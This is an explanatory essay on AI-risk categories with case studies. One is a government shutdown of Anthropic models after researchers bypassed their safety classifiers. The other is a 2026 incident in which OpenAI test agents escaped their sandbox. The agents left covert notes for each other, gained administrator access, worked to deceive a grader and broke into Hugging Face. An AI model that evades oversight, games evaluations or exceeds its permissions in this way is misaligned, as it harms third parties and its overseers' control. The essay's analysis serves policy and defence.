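# Frontier models, experimental agents, open weights and malicious use as separate sources of AI risk

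## Four labels that answer four different questions

AI risk is the possibility that developing or using artificial intelligence leads to harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep updating, had gathered 1,725 descriptions of such risks from 74 earlier lists by March 2026. Public debate and legislation rely on a much shorter list: frontier models (the most capable of their time), autonomous agents, open-weight models (which anyone can download) and malicious use. Each label describes a different aspect of a situation, although people often treat the four as separate kinds of AI system or as one danger. All four can apply to a single system, and the measures that would reduce the danger depend on which aspect the harm came from.

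### Weights, and who holds them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Text or an image goes in, each layer transforms it, and an answer comes out. Developers set the weights by training. In pre-training, they run enormous quantities of text through the network and gradually adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of "four score and seven", after which the most likely word is "years". In fine-tuning, which comes next, developers use a much smaller set of examples to turn the raw predictor into something useful, such as a chatbot.

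Rescorla puts the initial training of a model in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an existing model is cheap by comparison, and the smallest models run on an ordinary laptop. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore has nearly everything that was expensive about the model and can change it for relatively little money.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send requests to machines run by the developer or a licensed host. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. "Open source" is a stricter term that usually also requires the training code and data and a permissive licence, and most downloadable models do not meet that standard.

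The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, ranks the ways of releasing a model from least to most open. The first level is a model that no outsider can use, followed by access through an app, access through a programming interface, an interface that also lets customers fine-tune the model, downloadable weights, and finally weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. Unlike the more restricted forms of access, releasing downloadable weights cannot be undone. A hosting site can delete its own copy of a model, but people who have already downloaded it keep theirs, and the developer cannot make them install a fix.

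Weights can also get out without anyone deciding to publish them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they expected stolen weights to pose much the same risks as published ones, possibly with none of the mitigations. A model's abilities can also be copied without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Because distillation needs only outputs, it works on closed models too, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples.

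### Agents, harnesses and safeguards

A model on its own turns input into output and does nothing else. To make it an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, someone has to put software around it that supplies tools, memory and permissions. This software is the harness. (Rescorla writes "agent wrapper", and Bengio and colleagues "scaffolding".) It works as a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
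2. If the task needs a tool, the model's output names the tool in a fixed format.
3. The harness runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, usually without showing the user.
4. The loop repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer, which the harness passes on.

In Rescorla's example, a user asks for a meeting with two colleagues. One tool looks up when they are free, another creates the invitation, and the user sees only that the meeting is booked. Adding a tool requires only a description of it, not a change to the model. The same weights can therefore run a chatbot in one place and an agent with free access to someone's files and email in another. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, lists OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenClaw as harnesses. He warns that rules written for models will not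 cover such agentic systems, which may or may not use a frontier model.

An experimental agent is one that people run in a test, in research or as a hobby before they understand well how it behaves in that setting. This is risky because trained models are hard to predict. Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, but a model's behaviour on a new input can surprise its own developers, even when the input closely resembles the training examples. The same prompt may also give different results on different days. In a chat, the damage from a bad output is usually limited to a bad answer, but an agent may delete a file or make a payment.

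The serious form of failure is loss of control, which here means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot promptly stop it. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for a graver case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. An agent that kept deleting a user's email for ten minutes after being told to stop would meet the definition used here but fall far short of theirs.

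Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do, or for whom. Developers put some of them into the weights, mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Others surround the model: filters on inputs and outputs, checks on account holders, monitoring for abuse, and sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers have made jailbreaks harder, but Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still succeeded at a high rate.

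Once the weights are public, the safeguards around the model exist only if the person running it installs them, and further fine-tuning can undo the trained refusals. Rescorla therefore rates guardrails as modestly effective for hosted models and thinks it impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can switch to open ones. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better after download than the other measures, because the model has less dangerous knowledge to provide when someone removes its refusals.

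### The four questions

| Label | Question | What can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | How capable is the model, compared with the best of its time? | Newer models, which can push it off the frontier without any change to the model itself |
| Experimental agent | How do people run the model, and how well do they know what it will do there? | Testing, supervision, and the tools and permissions in the harness |
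| Open-weight model | Who can hold and alter the weights? | Publication or theft, and only in one direction |
| Malicious use | What does the person using the system intend? | A different user |

The labels can apply in almost any combination. A closed frontier model that helps a student with calculus fits only the "frontier model" label. Bengio and colleagues describe schoolchildren using "nudify" apps to make sexual images of classmates, which is malicious use that requires neither an agent nor a frontier model.

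"Frontier" is the hardest of the four labels to define because it is a matter of degree. Sexton's list of seven frontier models in May 2026 included DeepSeek V4, from a Chinese company known for open-weight releases. Rescorla wrote two months later that all of the most capable models were closed. Both can be right, because Sexton counted more models as frontier. The size of the gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models roughly 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public ones. One plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data and inflate the scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the gap on its page *Open-weight models*, counts some downloadable models among the most powerful systems in the world and describes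 them as getting closer to the best closed ones.

Legislators often use the amount of training computation as a stand-in for capability. It is easy to measure but becomes less reliable over time. Sexton notes that at least 30 models had passed the European Union's threshold by June 2025.

All four labels can apply at once, as in this made-up case. A gang gets money by posing as suppliers and company directors. It downloads an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed ones, rents some hardware, and runs the model in a harness with email, a voice generator and a web browser. It instructs the agent to obtain payments from a list of firms. Nobody in the gang has watched the agent work for more than an afternoon.

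Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which executives authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters. They also cite two experiments. In one, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In the other, people who had chatted for five minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time.

Changing one answer at a time separates the sources of harm:

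- If the model were closed, a provider would be carrying the traffic, and could notice the pattern, shut the account and keep records for the police. With a downloaded model there is no such provider, and investigators have a harder time tracing the messages to anyone.
- If the model were a few years older, the fraud would probably go on, with clumsier messages and fewer victims taken in.
- If there were no harness, gang members would have to send each message and make each call themselves, which limits how many firms they can reach in a day.
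- If the operator were honest, say a real supplier chasing real unpaid invoices, the crime would disappear. The untested agent would still be there, and it might still hound the wrong company or demand the wrong sum.

That last risk also applies when the gang runs the agent. The agent might write to a hospital that was not on the list, or carry on after the gang had told it to stop. The gang would then have caused harm it did not intend while carrying out its crime, and "malicious use" would describe only part of what happened.

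The choice of label also influences which remedy people favour. Limiting an agent's permissions helps prevent accidents, but here the gang sets the permissions. A rule on publishing weights would not affect a copy already on the gang's machines. Even before publication, the case for such a rule depends on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other means.

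### Where existing classifications put the same case

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structural risk to the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In misuse, a person applies it unethically. Structural risk comes from the incentives and competition around a technology. They objected that accident and misuse capture only the last step in a causal chain. Before a fatal Uber self-driving crash in 2018, for example, engineers had switched off an emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors'. One structural question Zwetsloot and Dafoe raised was whether a technology creates dual-use abilities that spread easily. This is close to asking who holds the weights, though they did not treat that as a separate category.

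The three categories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appear to derive from that scheme. Malicious use covers deliberate harm, including fraud (like the gang's), manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover loss of control and unreliable systems, like the one that sent the stray message to the hospital. Systemic risks, such as disrupted labour markets and weakened human autonomy, come from wide deployment across society. Bengio and colleagues say the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

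Of the four labels, only malicious use is one of the assessment's three risk categories. The frontier label sets the scope of the whole assessment, which covers risks arising from the most advanced AI capabilities. Agents come up mostly under malfunctions, as systems that leave people less time to intervene. Open weights appear in the chapter on managing risk, as something that makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. That placement is defensible, since published weights harm nobody until someone runs them, but a reader who looks only at the three categories would not learn that open weights matter.

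Slattery and colleagues classify the causes of risks by entity, intent and timing. The entity is a human, an AI system, or "other", which includes harms that arise between the two. A risk is intentional if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it was unexpected. The timing is before or after deployment. Of the risks in the lists they reviewed, 42% were caused by AI systems and 38% by humans, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional, and 62% arose after deployment and only 13% before it. The lists therefore give little coverage to harm during testing, such as when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

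Under this scheme, the gang's fraud is human, intentional and post-deployment. It would get the same code if the gang had used a closed chatbot through a stolen account, even though a provider could have stopped that and nobody can switch off the downloaded copy. "Intentional" also covers more than malice. A firm that automates its call centre, expecting to lay people off, causes an expected outcome without wishing anyone harm. Slattery and colleagues concede that assigning each risk to a human or an AI simplifies cases where the two interact, and that separating risks into before and after deployment fits poorly with models that developers keep updating.

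Their second scheme sorts risks by type of harm into 24 subdomains, one of which includes fraud. The subdomain closest to control of the weights is about power concentrating among those who own or can use powerful systems. No subdomain covers the opposite worry, that too many people hold the technology.

Mixing different questions in one list affects how a ranking of that list can be read. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate the 24 subdomains. "Dangerous capabilities" came out among the most severe, with an average estimate of 21.5% for catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years if practices stayed as they were. "Weapons and cyberattacks" was also in the top five. Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that the first entry is about what a system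 can do and the second is about what people do with it, and that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The ranking is still informative about what worries experts, but it would be a mistake to add the two estimates together or to read them as dangers competing for the same budget.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of sorting risks into categories. The dimensions are intent, the entity responsible, whether the harm comes from a model's competence or its failure, whether one AI or several are involved, whether the causal path is linear, whether the harm spills over to outsiders, and whether the harm is direct or a knock-on effect. Chin then matches remedies to values on these dimensions. This resembles asking four separate questions, but here too no dimension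 covers who controls the weights, and this omission affects the remedies. For intentional harm, Chin's suggestions include know-your-customer checks, which only work where a provider has customers to check, and the gang in the example is not a customer of any provider.

Control of the weights needs its own question because it determines who can still act once harm has begun. The provider of a closed model can patch it for every user at once or withdraw it, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can do neither reliably. The four labels also miss some harms. A translator who loses work to automation, or a patient who trusts a chatbot's wrong answer about a drug, may be harmed by AI without any experimental agent, published weights or ill will. The systemic and malfunction categories of Bengio and colleagues describe those two cases better than any of the four labels.

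## A closed frontier model under an export order

In June 2026 the US company Anthropic withdrew a closed frontier model from all customers worldwide, patched its safeguards and resumed sales within three weeks. It had to withdraw the model because the US Commerce Department had put it under export controls, which restrict access by nationality, after another company found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could withdraw and patch the model because it held the weights.

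### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The dispute grew out of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained the model and did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

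Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, a developer cannot easily build an excellent coding model that is bad at hacking.

Defenders can use the same skill to repair flaws before anyone attacks them, so Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2, and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

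Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had run Mythos Preview against a simulated company network with no active defences. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That result became important in June because GPT-5.5 was publicly available.

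### One model in two versions

On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for software developers, lists the same capabilities and price for both. The difference is that only Fable 5 comes with safety classifiers. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went only to approved Glasswing customers.

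A classifier here is a smaller AI system that watches an exchange as it happens and blocks the answer if the request or the output looks dangerous. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or testing a client's network by breaking into it. Professionals do this work every day, but a classifier cannot tell who is asking or whether they have permission, so it should block these requests too.
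- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers let many of these through and block a large share.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches, which should pass.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A day after the launch, a company representative acknowledged in Fortune (2026) that some benign requests from customers would be blocked at first.

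Instead of refusing a blocked request, Anthropic can route it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tell the user that it has done so. The user still gets an answer, but from a model less able to help with dangerous tasks. The classifiers also covered biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation.

Developers check accounts to decide which limits apply to each. For Mythos 5, Anthropic approved each customer and then left the classifiers off. In October 2026 it replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

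Anthropic also keeps customers' data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days so its staff can look back for attacks that the classifiers missed. Some business customers dislike this policy, and Anthropic has admitted that it has some downside for the company. The last resort is to withdraw the model altogether.

All of these measures run on machines between the customer and the weights. Anthropic leaves the classifiers off in Mythos 5, which restores the abilities they block in Fable 5. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights would bypass those machines and have roughly what a Mythos 5 customer has, without the vetting, the stored records or the possibility of being cut off.

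The safeguards can fail even when the developer keeps the weights. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI had made some progress towards one in a short trial.

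### The order of June 12

Three days after the launch, US officials phoned Anthropic. A source close to the company told Fox Business that on the first call the officials gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m. that day.

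Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement included "deemed exports". Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to provide the models to a customer in Paris, a French engineer in San Francisco or its own foreign employees.

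Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign. It announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was shutting off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

The government did not publicly explain the order at first. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, pieced together three motives from press reports: a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, concern about unauthorised Chinese access, and fear of cyberattacks. Anthropic later confirmed the part about Amazon in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which said that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

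The letter described a different danger. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026), based on a copy seen by Reuters, reports that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg's reporters read the same letter and concluded that Lutnick had given no basis for the restrictions beyond citing laws about that kind of use. Both accounts could be accurate if the letter mentioned the risk mainly in legal wording and gave no evidence for it.

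The Amazon report gave officials new information, which may have been enough to change their minds about Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model before release and approved it. Officials looking for a pretext to retaliate against the company would have been unlikely to do that, although relations were already bad before the order. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist.

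### Whether the order matched the danger

A jailbreak is a problem of malicious use, and a person's nationality doesn't show whether they intend harm. Under the letter, an American ransomware gang could have kept its Fable 5 account while a German hospital's security team lost theirs. Foreign engineers at Anthropic would also have lost access, including any needed to fix the safeguards.

Nationality makes more sense as a test if the worry is foreign military intelligence. The United States can prosecute its own criminals but has little hold over another state's officers, so keeping the technology from them is a reasonable aim. The test is still crude, because almost no foreigners work for hostile intelligence services, and those who do can use a stolen account or an American front company.

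Unlike the first worry, the second also explains why Lutnick included Mythos 5. The Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 has no classifiers to get past. It relied on customer vetting for protection, so the risk was that a vetted customer would give the wrong people access.

The government's conduct is easier to defend if it wanted a complete shutdown from the start, as the request to remove Fable 5 within 90 minutes suggests. A shutdown stops anyone from using a jailbreak, whatever their nationality, and export law may have been the quickest power available. But export law was a doubtful basis for a shutdown. Export control specialists told Reuters that customers normally reach AI models by remote access, which the export regulations do not control. One specialist said the Commerce Department had never used this authority under the Export Control Reform Act of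 2018 before.

Members of Congress raised similar doubts in a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked whether Lutnick had issued an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. They also asked whether he had gone through the consultation and public notice that the law requires before the department controls an emerging technology. The regulation they named concerns exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department's letter may therefore have focused on military intelligence because the chosen legal route required it, whatever had prompted officials to act.

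The choice of law had effects beyond Anthropic. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised that AI developers and their customers should now consider internal controls to establish users' nationality. Such checks would do very little against jailbreaks.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the bypass had revealed. Anthropic argued that the marginal risk was small. It reran the tasks in the Amazon report on other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If so, an attacker who lost Fable 5 on June 12 could have done the same work with another model that evening. Fortune (2026), citing a source with knowledge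 of the talks, reported that officials rejected this argument and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic in this exchange. AISI, which had no stake in the dispute, had run earlier tests that support the claim that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. But Anthropic chose and ran the comparison on the Amazon tasks itself, and the comparison shows only what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, which may be less than a persistent attacker could have got by the same method. Anthropic also called the behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work", although its own classification puts writing exploits in the high-risk group that Fable 5 should block, so a safeguard failed even if the demonstration was trivial.

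Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools rates 0, regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been serious, but the same output today would rate 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

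This is a sensible way to judge a single finding, and officials had no comparable standard in June. But when every developer applies it, the next jailbreak looks minor even as the total danger grows, because each new model raises the level of what is widely available. A regulator concerned with the total danger would need another measure.

### How the government lifted it

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quoted him as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the approved organisations, which could give their foreign employees access. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had assessed "diversion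 risks" before the decision, and that Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions.

The more dangerous version, Mythos 5, therefore came back first. This is understandable, because the dispute was about Fable 5's classifiers and nobody had shown that the vetting for Mythos 5 had failed. The new terms also fitted the risk better than the old ones. The department now assessed whether an organisation could be trusted with the model, and it no longer excluded employees of trusted organisations for being foreign nationals.

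The remaining controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. In its own, more detailed list of commitments, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research.

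Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It said that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. If Anthropic was right about marginal risk, the change inconvenienced its customers and added very little safety.

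Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce. It did not settle what power the government should have in the next case. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, cite the episode in support of it. An order like Lutnick's also works only if a company can switch the model off, which is a problem for anyone who wants export controls on open weights.

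OpenAI was under similar pressure. On the day Lutnick relaxed the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved.

### Frontier cyber capability in December 2026

The abilities at issue in June are no longer the most advanced. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had spent five months building it and had expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no planted way in.

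The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. They started without login credentials and got no instructions beyond the goal. These figures come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
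|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks.

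Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. A standard Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

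Having no internet connection or human guidance worked against the models. AISI thinks a better harness or a larger budget could improve the results, and regards the current ones as a minimum for what the models can do.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September 2026, gives a more mixed picture. It used real software and hardware, with challenges at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the highest level, "elite". OpenAI still treated the danger as serious, saying before the release that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its safety framework. A model is at that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

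AISI tested the model without its safeguards, so its results show more capability than a customer gets. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can try more than once, and a successful run costs $168, which would deter few criminals. Catching repeated attempts depends on monitoring and account checks.

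Peter Haigh, a senior technology official at the NCSC, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He still called the result a significant step up. The NCSC advised organisations to take outdated systems offline and treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

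## An unreleased model under test breaches Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, but for four more days neither company knew where the agents had come from. Hugging Face suggested two explanations during that time, and both were wrong.

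### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. To pass each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a target program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it would need.

Most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts its share at about 95%. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In a technical report published on August 26, the same day as the investigation, OpenAI described the unreleased model as comparable in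 scale to Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

When OpenAI (2026) first announced its part in the breach, it described the model as "pre-release". A week later it explained that the model was an internal prototype. A safety check that developers run only before release would therefore never have applied to it.

OpenAI had switched off several safeguards, some for a good reason. The classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests would have blocked the test, and a model that refuses a task gets a low score however able it is. OpenAI also ran the agents without the instructions to stay within bounds that models get in its commercial products, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

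The lack of monitoring is harder to justify. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It did not run them on these tests, although monitoring would not have lowered the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors it had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident.

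With so many other protections off, the sandbox was the main safeguard. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they could install software through an internal package service that many sandboxes shared.

### From a message board to Hugging Face

In May, two months before the breach, agents in training runs started leaving notes for each other in the package service, and some used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviors late that month. On June 27, a security tool flagged odd network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

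A week later the agents' traffic crashed the package service. OpenAI investigated and found that agents had gained administrator access. It closed the route they had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' notes. The people leading that response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

The next evening an agent stuck on an apparently impossible task found a new way to post messages, and asked for help. Many others were stuck too. There were 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the new message board. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work, and one agent with a large budget assigned jobs to hundreds of others.

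Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag. From then on they worked mostly on ways to deceive this grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on July 9 and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

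OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the grader worked.

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the public internet. The next day agents used these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to start running commands on its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. They reached 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for the site, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

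Early on July 12, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

### Two wrong guesses about the attacker

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. By then, the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from and had reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that the attacker was an autonomous agent system resembling a harness for security research, but it did not know which model the system used. It named two possibilities, a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without restrictions.

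Blocking a jailbreak, closing an attacker's account and checking customers more strictly would not have prevented the July breach. OpenAI had turned off its classifiers, so nobody had to trick them, and the only customer to investigate was OpenAI itself. If the first guess had been right, the obvious response would have been to train a classifier to block the jailbreak, as Anthropic did in June after Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards of Fable 5, and to close the attacker's account.

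The second guess, that an attacker had downloaded the model, would have supported limits on publishing weights. No provider could have cut off access, so the debate would have been about whether developers should release such models at all. The US government was receptive to the argument for limits. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that it was considering sanctions on Chinese models that same month, over claims that their developers had copied American ones. Restrictions on open weights would have had no effect on OpenAI's test, but they could have made it harder for Hugging Face to get the model it used to investigate the attack.

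Both guesses were based on the assumption that someone meant to do harm. This was reasonable because, as IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out, people had directed the earlier attacks by AI agents. In this case, the danger came from a frontier model running as an experimental agent, with no malicious user or published model involved. The most useful remedies were ones OpenAI could apply itself, namely separating the sandboxes properly, monitoring the test and stopping it at the first warning.

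The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI by comparing evidence. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked Hugging Face on July 17 whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that had broken into the company's research systems. The investigators preserved files that included Hugging Face credentials, and on July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI announced the connection on July 21.

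Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI from that server name without help. But in May OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and in early July it had dealt with a compromised package service. If Hugging Face had known about either event, it would have had a third possibility to consider.

### Why the defenders used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's team first tried using frontier models, through commercial interfaces, to help reconstruct the attack. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, like Fable 5's classifiers, they could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

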